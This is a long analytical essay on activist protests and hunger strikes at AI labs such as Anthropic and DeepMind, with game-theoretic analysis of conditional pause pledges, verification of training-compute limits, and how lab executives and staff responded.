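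A protest could still matter to someone who already agrees with it. An employee who has been meaning to raise a concern may find it easier when colleagues are talking about the protester outside. At DeepMind, Waite watched a part-time researcher come out to ask about the strike because he thought the discussion was important. Many others looked down as they walked past, perhaps out of guilt or perhaps just to avoid being approached, as people do with charity collectors.

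Persuading employees to resign can also backfire, because those most likely to leave over safety are the ones safety-minded outsiders most want inside. If ten of them quit and nobody else does, the lab may become less careful without slowing down. Activists who want the lab to shut down will not mind much, since they already think its safety work is inadequate. Former employees can also say things in public that current ones can't. Coxon and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic before he resigned, both warned the public as they left. Whether such resignations do more good than harm depends on how much those employees could have achieved by staying, which neither side can measure well.

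### A reputation worth threatening

Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit, and probably helps it with customers and politicians too. One argument for targeting Anthropic is that protesters can threaten this reputation and that the company will make concessions to protect it.

Other campaigns have worked on the same principle. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, organised a boycott of Heinz's Star-Kist tuna because the fishing killed dolphins. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, recount that the institute's director wanted to call Heinz a slaughterer of dolphins because the company liked to present itself as "health-conscious and caring". He did not claim the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's sales. Amer and Bonardi's summary of the research is that firms tend to address activists' complaints when the risk to their reputation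 is high, and have less reason to otherwise.

But a company can protect its reputation without conceding anything. McDonnell and King studied 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases advertising each company's good works, such as donations or environmental programmes. The average rose from about 2.4 in the six months before the boycott to about 3.4 in the six months after. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell explained in Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* that companies with good reputations worry about losing them and respond defensively.

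Their data also showed an exception that fits Anthropic fairly well. Highly regarded companies that had already advertised many good works were less likely to react, which McDonnell and King attribute to executives feeling protected. By that reasoning, a lab that already publishes a lot about safety might ignore a man protesting in a folding chair, though it might also ignore him because he was alone.

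Research on 300 large companies by McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule is somewhat encouraging for activists. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* reports that the companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to take first steps that led to wider reforms. King thinks a company may begin by trying to shield itself from attack and end up creating "a real pathway for change". For example, a safety team set up for public relations might gain real authority. However, the steps in this research took years, and many protesters think they have only a year or two.

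Safety insiders also worry that if the threat works and damages Anthropic, customers and recruits will go to other labs. If those labs are less careful, everyone will be worse off. Claude rose up the app charts during the QuitGPT boycott, which suggests that protests can move customers between labs, although in that case Anthropic benefited.

How much this matters depends on how different the labs are. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview recorded during his fast, Reichstadter says Stop AI considers superintelligence "inherently too dangerous" for anyone ever to build. Someone who believes that has little reason to care which lab is ahead, but someone who thinks a careful developer might halve the risk has very good reason to care, and should want protesters to protest at other labs or at least treat the labs alike.

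### Making the race look acceptable

Another argument is that Anthropic does harm by being careful. Voters and politicians may tolerate a dangerous race because some of the companies in it seem responsible, and talented researchers who would refuse to work for a reckless company may join a conscientious one. If so, a protest that damages Anthropic's image does more to slow the race than the same protest at a less trusted company.

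Some critics in the effective altruism movement have made related complaints. They say Anthropic's founders sped up AI development, both at OpenAI and afterwards, without achieving any safety breakthrough that would justify it. They also say its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then released models that did. Wilkins argued more simply that people frightened by a technology would not raise $13 billion to develop it further, as Anthropic had just done.

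The claim about recruits is plausible, because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. The claim about public tolerance is weaker, because xAI and Meta have raised or spent enormous sums without a comparable reputation for safety, and no government has stopped them. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would probably hire many of its researchers and carry on. Reichstadter's demand partly avoids this problem, since he wanted Anthropic to spend its resources on negotiations to halt the global race. A lab that gave up its own work and lobbied for a ban would be much harder to use as an excuse for continuing.

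### Less careful companies, and governments

Activists accused of sparing the worst offenders can reply that they have protested against those companies too. They have picketed or marched to Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and Stop AI's first blockades were at OpenAI.

This reply works for pickets and marches but less well for hunger strikes, since nobody has reported one at the offices of xAI, Meta or OpenAI. Activists have put the most personal pressure on Amodei and Hassabis, two of the executives who have spoken most openly about the danger. Trazzi's belief that Anthropic's people were more likely to respond explains why. This makes sense for a tactic that relies on conscience, but it also means that a company can avoid hunger strikes by appearing to have no conscience.

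Samin raised a different objection to Trazzi's demand on DeepMind. He thought it extremely unlikely that every major AI company would agree to pause unless the US government told them to. He asked why Trazzi didn't tell Hassabis to ask governments to stop everyone.

He was probably right that a lasting halt would need governments, and most of the groups accept this. But a lab can help bring about a law or a treaty, as Reichstadter and Coxon both wanted Anthropic to do. Officials who have ignored a few dozen protesters might listen to a company that asked them to restrict its own business. Reichstadter also thought that a protest could reach the government through the public. In the *Day 16* interview, he cited an episode from the civil rights movement that, he said, changed how the whole country saw the issue and led directly to the Civil Rights Act.

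Samin's objection therefore counts against demands that a company could meet without involving a government. If he is right, it would be better to ask a lab to lobby for a law.

### Which companies activists usually pick

Activists in other fields also tend to pick companies that look virtuous. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) uses data on boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005 to test whether a good image protects a company from activists or attracts them.

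Sharon Gilad reviewed an earlier version of the study in 2013 for Jotwell, an online law journal. According to her review, King and McDonnell tested whether good deeds and a good reputation make a company less likely to be boycotted (a "halo") or more likely (a "liability"). They measured good deeds by counting the company's announcements about social responsibility in the six months before a boycott. More announcements and a better reputation were each associated with a higher chance of a boycott, which fits the liability hypothesis. Gilad doesn't give the size of these effects.

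King and McDonnell offer two explanations. A company that claims to be responsible creates expectations, so people notice when it falls short. Activists also want an audience, and a well-known, admired company gives them one.

Gilad was not surprised by the result for reputation, because a company's reputation mostly reflects its commercial success and activists like visible targets. The result for good deeds troubled her more. If it holds generally, activists press responsible companies to improve further and leave irresponsible ones alone. Safety insiders make a very similar complaint about protests at Anthropic. She allowed that the announcements might be poor evidence of how the companies really behaved, and that activists might have seen through them.

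The finding warrants caution. McDonnell and King drew the boycotts in their 2013 study from national newspapers, which they acknowledged give more attention to campaigns against high-profile companies. If the 2015 chapter relied on the same kind of source, it would miss boycotts of obscure companies and overstate how much reputation attracts activists. The 2013 study also measured reputation using *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies, which surveys executives and industry analysts. Their opinion of a company may be very different from an activist's.

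Research on clothing companies suggests the same. Tim Bartley, lead author of a study described in *Firms named and shamed*, said nearly all the large American ones in the 1990s could credibly have been accused of profiting from sweatshops, but activists targeted only a few. Visible companies with good reputations seemed more "shameable". Size and market power mattered too.

*Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) proposes a more complicated pattern, in which activists target both companies that have given way readily in the past, because they are easy to beat, and companies that have resisted most stubbornly, because they make people angry. Companies in the middle should get the least attention. The theory is about how a company has treated earlier activists, and Anthropic had hardly any record of that when Reichstadter arrived, so the theory gives little basis for casting Anthropic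 as the receptive company and OpenAI as the stubborn one.

The lab protests fit this research only partly. Anthropic had always presented itself as the careful lab, but PauseAI's early pickets were at better-known companies. By the time Reichstadter set up his chair, Anthropic was worth $183 billion. A reputation for safety seems to have made a company an attractive target only once it was important. Distance also matters, because protesters can walk between the San Francisco offices in an afternoon, and between DeepMind and Meta in London in a few minutes.

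Still, commercial success can't be the whole explanation, because xAI was also rich and famous, and protesters stopped there only once, during a march. Trazzi named employees' concern for safety and Amodei's public warnings among his reasons, which is better evidence than any correlation here.

### Executives, employees and the press

An office protest has at least three audiences, and the arguments for choosing a safety-focused lab do not all need the same one.

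Reichstadter's argument about Amodei's words can work only if an executive is willing to listen. It could in principle succeed in a private conversation, without cameras or sympathetic staff, but an executive can ignore a stranger in the lobby with almost no consequences unless someone else is watching.

A protest meant to persuade a lab's staff only has to reach the employees who walk past it. It doesn't need press coverage, so the best target is the lab whose employees worry most about AI safety, however obscure that lab is. By this standard, Anthropic was a good choice even in 2025.

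The arguments about reputation and about making the race look acceptable depend on press coverage, because a protest nobody hears about can't hurt a company's image. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* doubted that many people would hear about the strike. The reader said Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting the danger, and expected the strike to reach mainly people who already agreed with it.

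King's research gives some reason to expect more coverage than that. According to a Kellogg School of Management summary of his study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies, the most admired companies were unaffected at first, but they were such unusual targets that they soon drew more coverage than companies with poor reputations. King told Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research that media attention was the best predictor of a boycott's success, ahead of the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered Reichstadter and Trazzi, according to Morgan. This was good coverage for a three-person hunger strike, though most of the public would not have seen it.

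Samin argued that a hunger strike works by making its target look like a villain for refusing. Trazzi replied that he had never framed Hassabis as one. Newspaper readers may need a villain to follow the story, but employees who like and trust their boss will probably stop listening if protesters portray him as one.

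## Would a pledge to pause if rivals pause change anything?

Stop the AI Race, the campaign that led the San Francisco marches, asks lab chiefs to promise to pause if their rivals do. They could make this promise without pausing anything. It could still matter if the main thing keeping each lab from pausing is the fear of being the only one to pause. But it won't help if each lab would rather keep going while the others pause, because nobody can enforce it.

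### What the demand leaves open

The campaign's website, quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), says "Every major AI lab CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development", with the condition "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Sloan liked this demand because companies could conceivably meet it. It is short enough to fit on a placard partly because it doesn't define its difficult terms.

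The marchers have gone to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so those four presumably count as major labs. It is less clear whether Meta or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do. A few days before the July march, Trazzi worded the condition as "every other major AI company (and China)", which could mean the Chinese government, every Chinese developer, or both. Requiring more parties to pause makes the pledge safer for the company making it, but less likely to take effect.

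"Frontier" is an awkward term because what counts as the frontier changes over time. A company a year behind the leaders could train throughout a pause and catch up without building anything more capable than existing models, and the leaders would have to decide whether it had broken the deal. The demand also leaves unclear whether a lab may keep training a finished model, which can make it much more capable.

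"Credibly" could mean anything from a sincere post on X to inspectors in every data centre. The wording also sets no minimum length for the pause, so a lab could satisfy it by pausing for a month.

The wording "does the same" creates another problem. If Altman and Amodei each promise to pause if the other pauses, both can keep that promise while racing indefinitely, because neither has paused first. Trazzi avoided this problem in 2025 by asking Hassabis to have DeepMind halt if the other major companies *agreed* to halt, which wouldn't have required any company to stop first. The campaign may intend the same condition now, but a lab chief would want that in writing.

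*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a neater pledge, meant for lab employees. Each signer would stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed, and everyone would know when the pledge had taken effect. N and K are still blank because the author wanted to survey lab staff about which version they would accept.

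### Two labs and some arithmetic

Suppose there are only two labs, and each must decide whether to pause or race before it knows what the other will do. The table gives invented scores for how well each outcome suits the lab that is choosing.

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other lab pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will help.

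In this situation, a public statement can change what a lab does. A lab that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of pausing will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and pausing only 2. If the rival's chief executive then makes a promise that raises the estimate to 80%, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the lab has a reason to pause even without a contract. Trazzi was hoping for roughly this in 2025 when he said that enough public statements would produce global coordination.

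Even a lab that secretly plans to race wants its rival to believe its pledge to pause, because it scores 3 if the rival pauses and only 2 if the rival doesn't. Each lab should therefore discount the other's pledge.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would have the market to itself. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* from pausing. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing, since 5 is more than 4. Both labs therefore race, whatever they have pledged, and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from pausing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) used for the labs' position.

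A binding pledge that takes effect only if both labs sign works in either version, provided someone can verify it. A lab scores 4 if both sign and 2 otherwise, because without a deal both labs race. Signing therefore doesn't lower a lab's score, even if the other lab refuses.

Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret training run with probability *d*, early enough for the other lab to resume and for both to end up with 2. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, the expected value of cheating is 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. That is less than the 4 from keeping the deal whenever *d* is above 1/3. A cautious lab would still want a much higher chance of detection before signing, since it gets 0 if its rival cheats undetected.

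Non-binding statements become much less useful as the number of labs grows. Suppose a lab has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, and one defector is enough to spoil the pause. The chance that all five pause is about 59%, so even a lab this optimistic about its rivals races. With a binding pledge, a lab doesn't have to estimate those odds, but any one company can block the pledge by refusing to sign.

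Which version is more realistic depends on what lab chiefs think they would gain by racing alone. One who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone has little reason to want to build it first. But one who trusts his own company more than its rivals might value a lead very highly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards better practices when it leads, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

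### What inspectors would have to check

The most practical thing to limit is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply.

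A training run of that size is hard to hide in a small office. It would take about 29,000 chips running for three months, if each managed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Inspectors could count advanced chips as they left the factory, visit the data centres that bought them, and compare the centres' electricity use with what the owners said they were doing.

A pause would still let companies run existing models for customers, and they use the same chips for that as for training. So inspectors would need records of what the chips were computing that could prove no large training run had taken place, without revealing the company's secrets. They would also have to add up smaller runs, or a lab could split a large run into several that each stayed below the compute limit. The limit would need to fall over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less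 compute. If AI systems do much of the research into those methods, the limit might have to fall quickly.

Amodei's main proposal for checking promises is to embed outside evaluators in labs, with access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Evaluators could notice research that never shows up as a large training run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea, but Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators at those two labs also can't show that a third company has stopped.

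For that reason, many people want governments involved. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, and some suggested an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. The imaginary supporter in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* thinks monitoring data centres could be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring. He also proposes agreeing in advance on what level of danger would start the pause and what controls must exist before it ends. Trazzi's demand includes neither, so the labs could spend the whole pause arguing about when to end it.

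### What the lab chiefs have said

By July 2026 the companies had not replied directly to the campaign's demand, according to Financial Express. But several had talked about pausing or slowing down.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said or did | Condition | Meets the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | "I think so", on a collective pause | Other companies join | Nearly, but not a commitment |
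| February | Anthropic | Narrowed its old promise to pause | Anthropic has a significant lead | No |
| June | Anthropic's research institute | Expects it would slow down or pause | Others near the frontier verifiably do so | Nearly, but not a commitment |
| July | More than 1,200 lab employees, and Amodei | Asked for the tools to control the pace | None | No |
| September | Amodei, with support from Altman and Musk | Called for slower progress | Some steps need coordination | No |
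| November | Amodei | Delayed one training run and rejected a pause | None for the delay | No |

Hassabis answered "I think so" in an interview with a Bloomberg journalist, and the campaign cites his answer on its website. Of the three main lab chiefs, he has come closest to personally accepting the principle. But his answer was an opinion about a hypothetical case. He also runs only one part of Google, and his superiors might not let him halt it.

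By contrast, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy sets out the extra safeguards Anthropic must introduce as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

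Anthropic's new condition depends on how far behind its rivals are, whereas the marchers' condition depends on whether rivals have stopped. Two labs that are nearly level could both follow Anthropic's rule and never pause. Labs are often that close. In November, Amodei wrote that the American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

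In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. The report said that if systems existed to verify a global slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out that Anthropic had not promised to act alone. A Fudan University summary adds that the institute planned to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss how a pause might work.

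Sloan saw the spirit of the marchers' demand in that sentence, and some of its wording is more precise than theirs, with "at or near the frontier" instead of "major" and "verifiable" instead of "credibly". But "expect" is weaker than "will", and a company could meet the commitment by slowing down without pausing. The commitment also depends on verification systems that nobody has built yet.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in late July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave an early count of the signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200. They warned that competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder reported that Amodei signed.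 Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for preparations, not yet for a change of pace. Someone who thought a pause in 2026 would be a mistake could therefore sign. Still, a conditional pledge would need the tools the letter requested before it could bind anyone.

The language became more urgent in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed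 only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports both replies. Hassabis also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

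None of them promised to pause. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would still allow recursive self-improvement, as would the looser version of Trazzi's 2025 request, which covered only releases.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, described more concrete action than his first and was blunter about pausing. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. When a new model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

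That is hard to reconcile with what Amodei's own institute said in June. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and Anthropic can build it safely. If every country joined a pause, only the first reason would no longer apply. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable, and suspects his answer is no. The June sentence is the closest any lab has come to publishing a conditional pledge, but until Amodei answers, it is unclear whether he still stands behind it.

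### Is it just talk?

Companies may easily break a pledge that required no sacrifice to make. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives Boeing as an example of competition undoing self-restraint, because the company hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The article acknowledges that scientists did restrain themselves after the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, but they weren't under the financial pressure of an upcoming share sale. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the chief executives who signed the July letter "could just stop."

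Anthropic's change of policy in February seems to be the best evidence for this objection, since the company backed away from a written commitment when it became inconvenient. But that commitment applied whatever rivals did, so keeping it could have left Anthropic pausing alone, the outcome that scores 0. A conditional pledge doesn't require any lab to pause alone, so it ought to be easier to keep, though a lab that wanted to escape could always claim that some rival had not really stopped.

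When Anthropic announced its delay, Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, so at least one large competitor wasn't waiting. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading. This suggests that a short pause isn't ruinous for a company that pauses alone, though one morning of trading is weak evidence and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

A public pledge could also be useful before it took effect. If Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all made one, politicians could no longer say that the industry would never accept a binding pause. Holdouts would be easier to identify. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", and a pledge that depends on every major lab would presumably require his support.

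### What about China?

When the employees' letter came out, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This is a strong objection to a pause by American companies alone but a weak one to Trazzi's demand, because the pledge would take effect only if Chinese developers stopped too. In the comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent confuses the two and keeps attacking a unilateral pause, however often the supporter says he wants a mutual one.

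A stronger objection is that China won't join, so the pledge will never have any effect. The supporter in the dialogue replies that China is losing the race, so it has more reason than America to accept a pause. He admits that China might refuse, and suggests preparing the agreement now in case a serious accident changes minds on both sides.

American policy may make China less likely to sign such a pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to coordinate with China while denying it advanced chips, and that he says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If the Chinese government sees the plan that way, it will want something in return for agreeing to pause while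 it is behind.

A short pause could be useful even without China. Amodei put the American lead at six to 12 months at most, usually less. The American labs could stop for two or three months and probably still be ahead at the end, though they would have to trust that estimate and each other.

### Competition law

Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He was probably thinking of competition law, which in the United States and Europe restricts agreements between rivals. If the largest AI companies agreed to stop improving their products, regulators might treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies wanted to prevent a disaster. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

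The marchers' demand carries less antitrust risk than a signed pact, because a lab chief who says only what his own company would do has not agreed to anything with a rival. A regulator might still see a set of matching statements as an invitation to collude. The binding version of the pledge works best in the arithmetic, but it is also the most likely to need an antitrust exemption or a new law. Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, so American labs are unlikely to get either from his administration soon.

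A more cynical worry is that a pause would keep today's leading labs ahead, and some critics read every safety letter from a big lab as lobbying to keep smaller competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said of Amodei's November proposals that the established labs would write the rules and "close the club behind them". Pausing only frontier training would partly address this worry, because smaller companies could keep building anything below the limit.

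### Why wait for the others?

Some protesters think it is a mistake to make a pause conditional on rivals pausing. If Reichstadter is right that no company may endanger people like this, a competitor's actions don't excuse it. Callender's demands on Anthropic don't depend on what its rivals do either.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay reminded him of a driver who proposes slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He thinks the driver has to stop.

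Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the position that companies, their employees and even countries that understand the danger should stop whether or not others do. He supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks survival may depend on careful people at the leading labs, whom SURA would already have persuaded to leave. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks that people who quit while raising the alarm clearly do good, and that the two camps differ less in practice than they seem to.

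They differ on how to score the outcome where both labs race. The two-lab example gives each lab 2, which assumes that a race is bad but survivable. Someone who expects any race to end in extinction would make it 0. A lab would then never do worse by pausing, because it would score 4 by pausing and 3 by racing if its rival paused, and 0 either way if its rival raced. It would therefore have no reason to wait for anyone's pledge. Alexander would presumably keep the number above 0, because he thinks that careful labs could still win some of the races.

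## How did the labs' executives and employees respond?

The labs have said very little about the protesters outside their offices, and none of their chief executives is reported to have met a hunger striker. Sam Altman once stopped to argue with a group of students, in May 2023. A few employees have come out to talk, but most of the evidence that staff sympathise comes from the protesters. OpenAI reacted much more visibly in November 2025, when a co-founder of Stop AI allegedly threatened to kill people at its offices.

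### Declining to comment

Reichstadter asked Amodei for a meeting and sat outside Anthropic for 30 days without getting an answer. Google DeepMind gave The Verge a statement, but Hassabis did not make the public promise that Trazzi had asked for. Morgan's claim that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded to the strikes of September 2025 is therefore slightly too strong.

At about the same time, DeepMind chose to answer other critics, replying to British politicians about its safety reports. Unlike the two protesters, the politicians could change the law.

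One LessWrong user thought Hassabis would have given up almost nothing by making the promise Trazzi asked for, since the other companies would never agree to stop. Hassabis said something close to it in an interview four months later. He may have changed his mind, or he may not have wanted to seem to give in to a hunger strike. Any company would have reason to avoid that, because if a week without food produced a statement, other people would have a reason to fast for longer and ask for more. But silence can hurt a company too, and another commenter in the same discussion suggested that it made the chief executives look unfeeling.

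Anthropic did not immediately reply when KALW asked about Stop AI's protest on 17 November 2026. The company was two days from going public, and American securities rules limit what a company can say at such a time, so its silence that week means less than usual. Amodei still published his second essay on pacing AI on 30 November, the eighth day of Callender's fast. In it he rejected a pause, the marchers' main demand, though he may not have been responding to them. Tom's Hardware covered Callender's strike without quoting any response from Anthropic.

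OpenAI had not commented on the February 2025 blockade when KTVU published its story. By July 2026, no lab had directly answered Stop the AI Race, which said it would be outside Anthropic's headquarters every day until its demands were met. The Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) describes workers going in and out past the group's large black flag on 20 July.

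By late 2026, the labs had been missing reporters' deadlines for comment for more than two years, although any single report that a company "did not immediately respond" may only mean that it missed that deadline.

### Altman's argument with a student

After speaking to an Oxford University business society in May 2023, Altman went over to talk to students who were outside with signs that read "stop the AGI suicide race". One of them, Gideon Futerman, told him to stop trying to build AGI and start making sure that AI systems could be safe, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), which relied on a report in The Guardian. Futerman said that if they both thought AGI could be very dangerous, he didn't see why anyone should take the risk. Futerman spoke at PauseAI's London protest a year later.

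Altman agreed that racing towards AGI and failing to make progress on safety were both bad. But he said the only way to reach safety was through "capability progress", meaning that researchers had to build stronger systems to understand them.

Some people who work on AI safety accept a version of Altman's argument. Methods that control a weak model may fail on a stronger one, and researchers can't find out which ones fail until they have a stronger model to test. But this reasoning would justify building each new model in turn, including the one that turned out to be uncontrollable, unless Altman could also say what evidence would lead a lab to refuse to build the next one. Futerman was unconvinced. Altman told the reporter that it was good to have such conversations.

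PauseAI's list of protests dates Altman's conversation with protesters to 24 May at University College London. The exchange with Futerman almost certainly took place at a hotel on 23 May. VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* places the business society's event at the Londoner on that date. The Guardian's interviewer also met Altman on 23 May, the day after OpenAI published its ideas for regulating superintelligence. Altman may have talked to protesters again at the university, or PauseAI may have confused the two events.

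At the university, about half a dozen young men with signs stood beside the queue for a 985-seat hall, and one used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, noted that they also stopped to chat thoughtfully with people who had come to hear Altman. Alistair Stewart, who helped organise the protest, wanted labs to build nothing more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment. He and Altman therefore disagreed about whether researchers could solve alignment with existing models. Stewart told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, although he had been at its DeepMind picket five days earlier.

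Inside the hall, Altman came closer to answering the protesters' main fear. He said he used to imagine superintelligence as a single, extremely capable system, which would be very dangerous. He now expected it to emerge from everything people did with billions of copies of increasingly powerful tools. This would help if the danger came from concentrating power in one machine, but much less if the copies all came from the same model, because they would share any flaw in its goals.

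Altman's next well-documented encounter was in November 2025, when a member of Stop AI's legal team served him with a subpoena for the trial of the OpenAI blockaders. He was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with Steve Kerr, a basketball coach, at the time. The encounter did not lead to a conversation, though Goldman says that it made national headlines.

### What staff did at the door

Reporters saw some of the employees' reactions, and protesters described others.

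| Place and date | What employees did | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, September 2025 | Several researchers stopped to chat; many more looked at the floor | Waite, a journalist |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | Some told the strikers that they supported them | Trazzi only |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | A close colleague passed Trazzi's letter to Hassabis | Trazzi only |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | People who were probably staff avoided eye contact | Platformer's reporter |
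| Anthropic, July 2026 | Workers walked in and out past the protest | Los Angeles Times |

The part-time researcher who came out while Waite was there said that he was curious about people's opinions and that he listened. He also pointed out that the strikers were not the first to worry about AI. He showed interest, but not quite support. The only evidence of support comes from Trazzi, who wrote during the strike that people from Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had encouraged him. He later claimed "internal support from employees at DeepMind" when he released his documentary, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. He gave no names in either post.

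Trazzi was well placed to judge because he was there every day, and some DeepMind employees probably sympathised. But strikers hear mostly from people who like what they are doing, since an employee who thinks a hunger strike is foolish is unlikely to tell a striker so. Trazzi could have had a dozen friendly conversations even if nearly everyone in the office disapproved.

Employees have rarely replied to the protesters online under their own names. The long LessWrong argument about the 2025 strikes was mainly between Trazzi and Mikhail Samin, neither of whom worked at these labs.

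David Krueger, who spoke at the Ban RSI rally in November 2026, doubted that the protests would have much effect on Anthropic's staff. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", meaning that they had uncritically accepted the company's outlook, though this was an outsider's impression. Anthropic's employees can come to disagree with it, as Coxon and Mrinank Sharma did when they left with public warnings, but neither is known to have changed his mind because of a protest. If Krueger is right about most of the others, several of the rally's signs were unlikely to persuade many people, because they made sense only to Anthropic employees.

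### Why employees keep quiet

Employees who don't support the protesters' demands probably do so most often because they agree with their lab's approach. Someone who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway, and that a careful lab should be among the first to build it, has no reason to support a demand that the lab stop. People with that view are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and working every day with colleagues who share it must make it harder to doubt.

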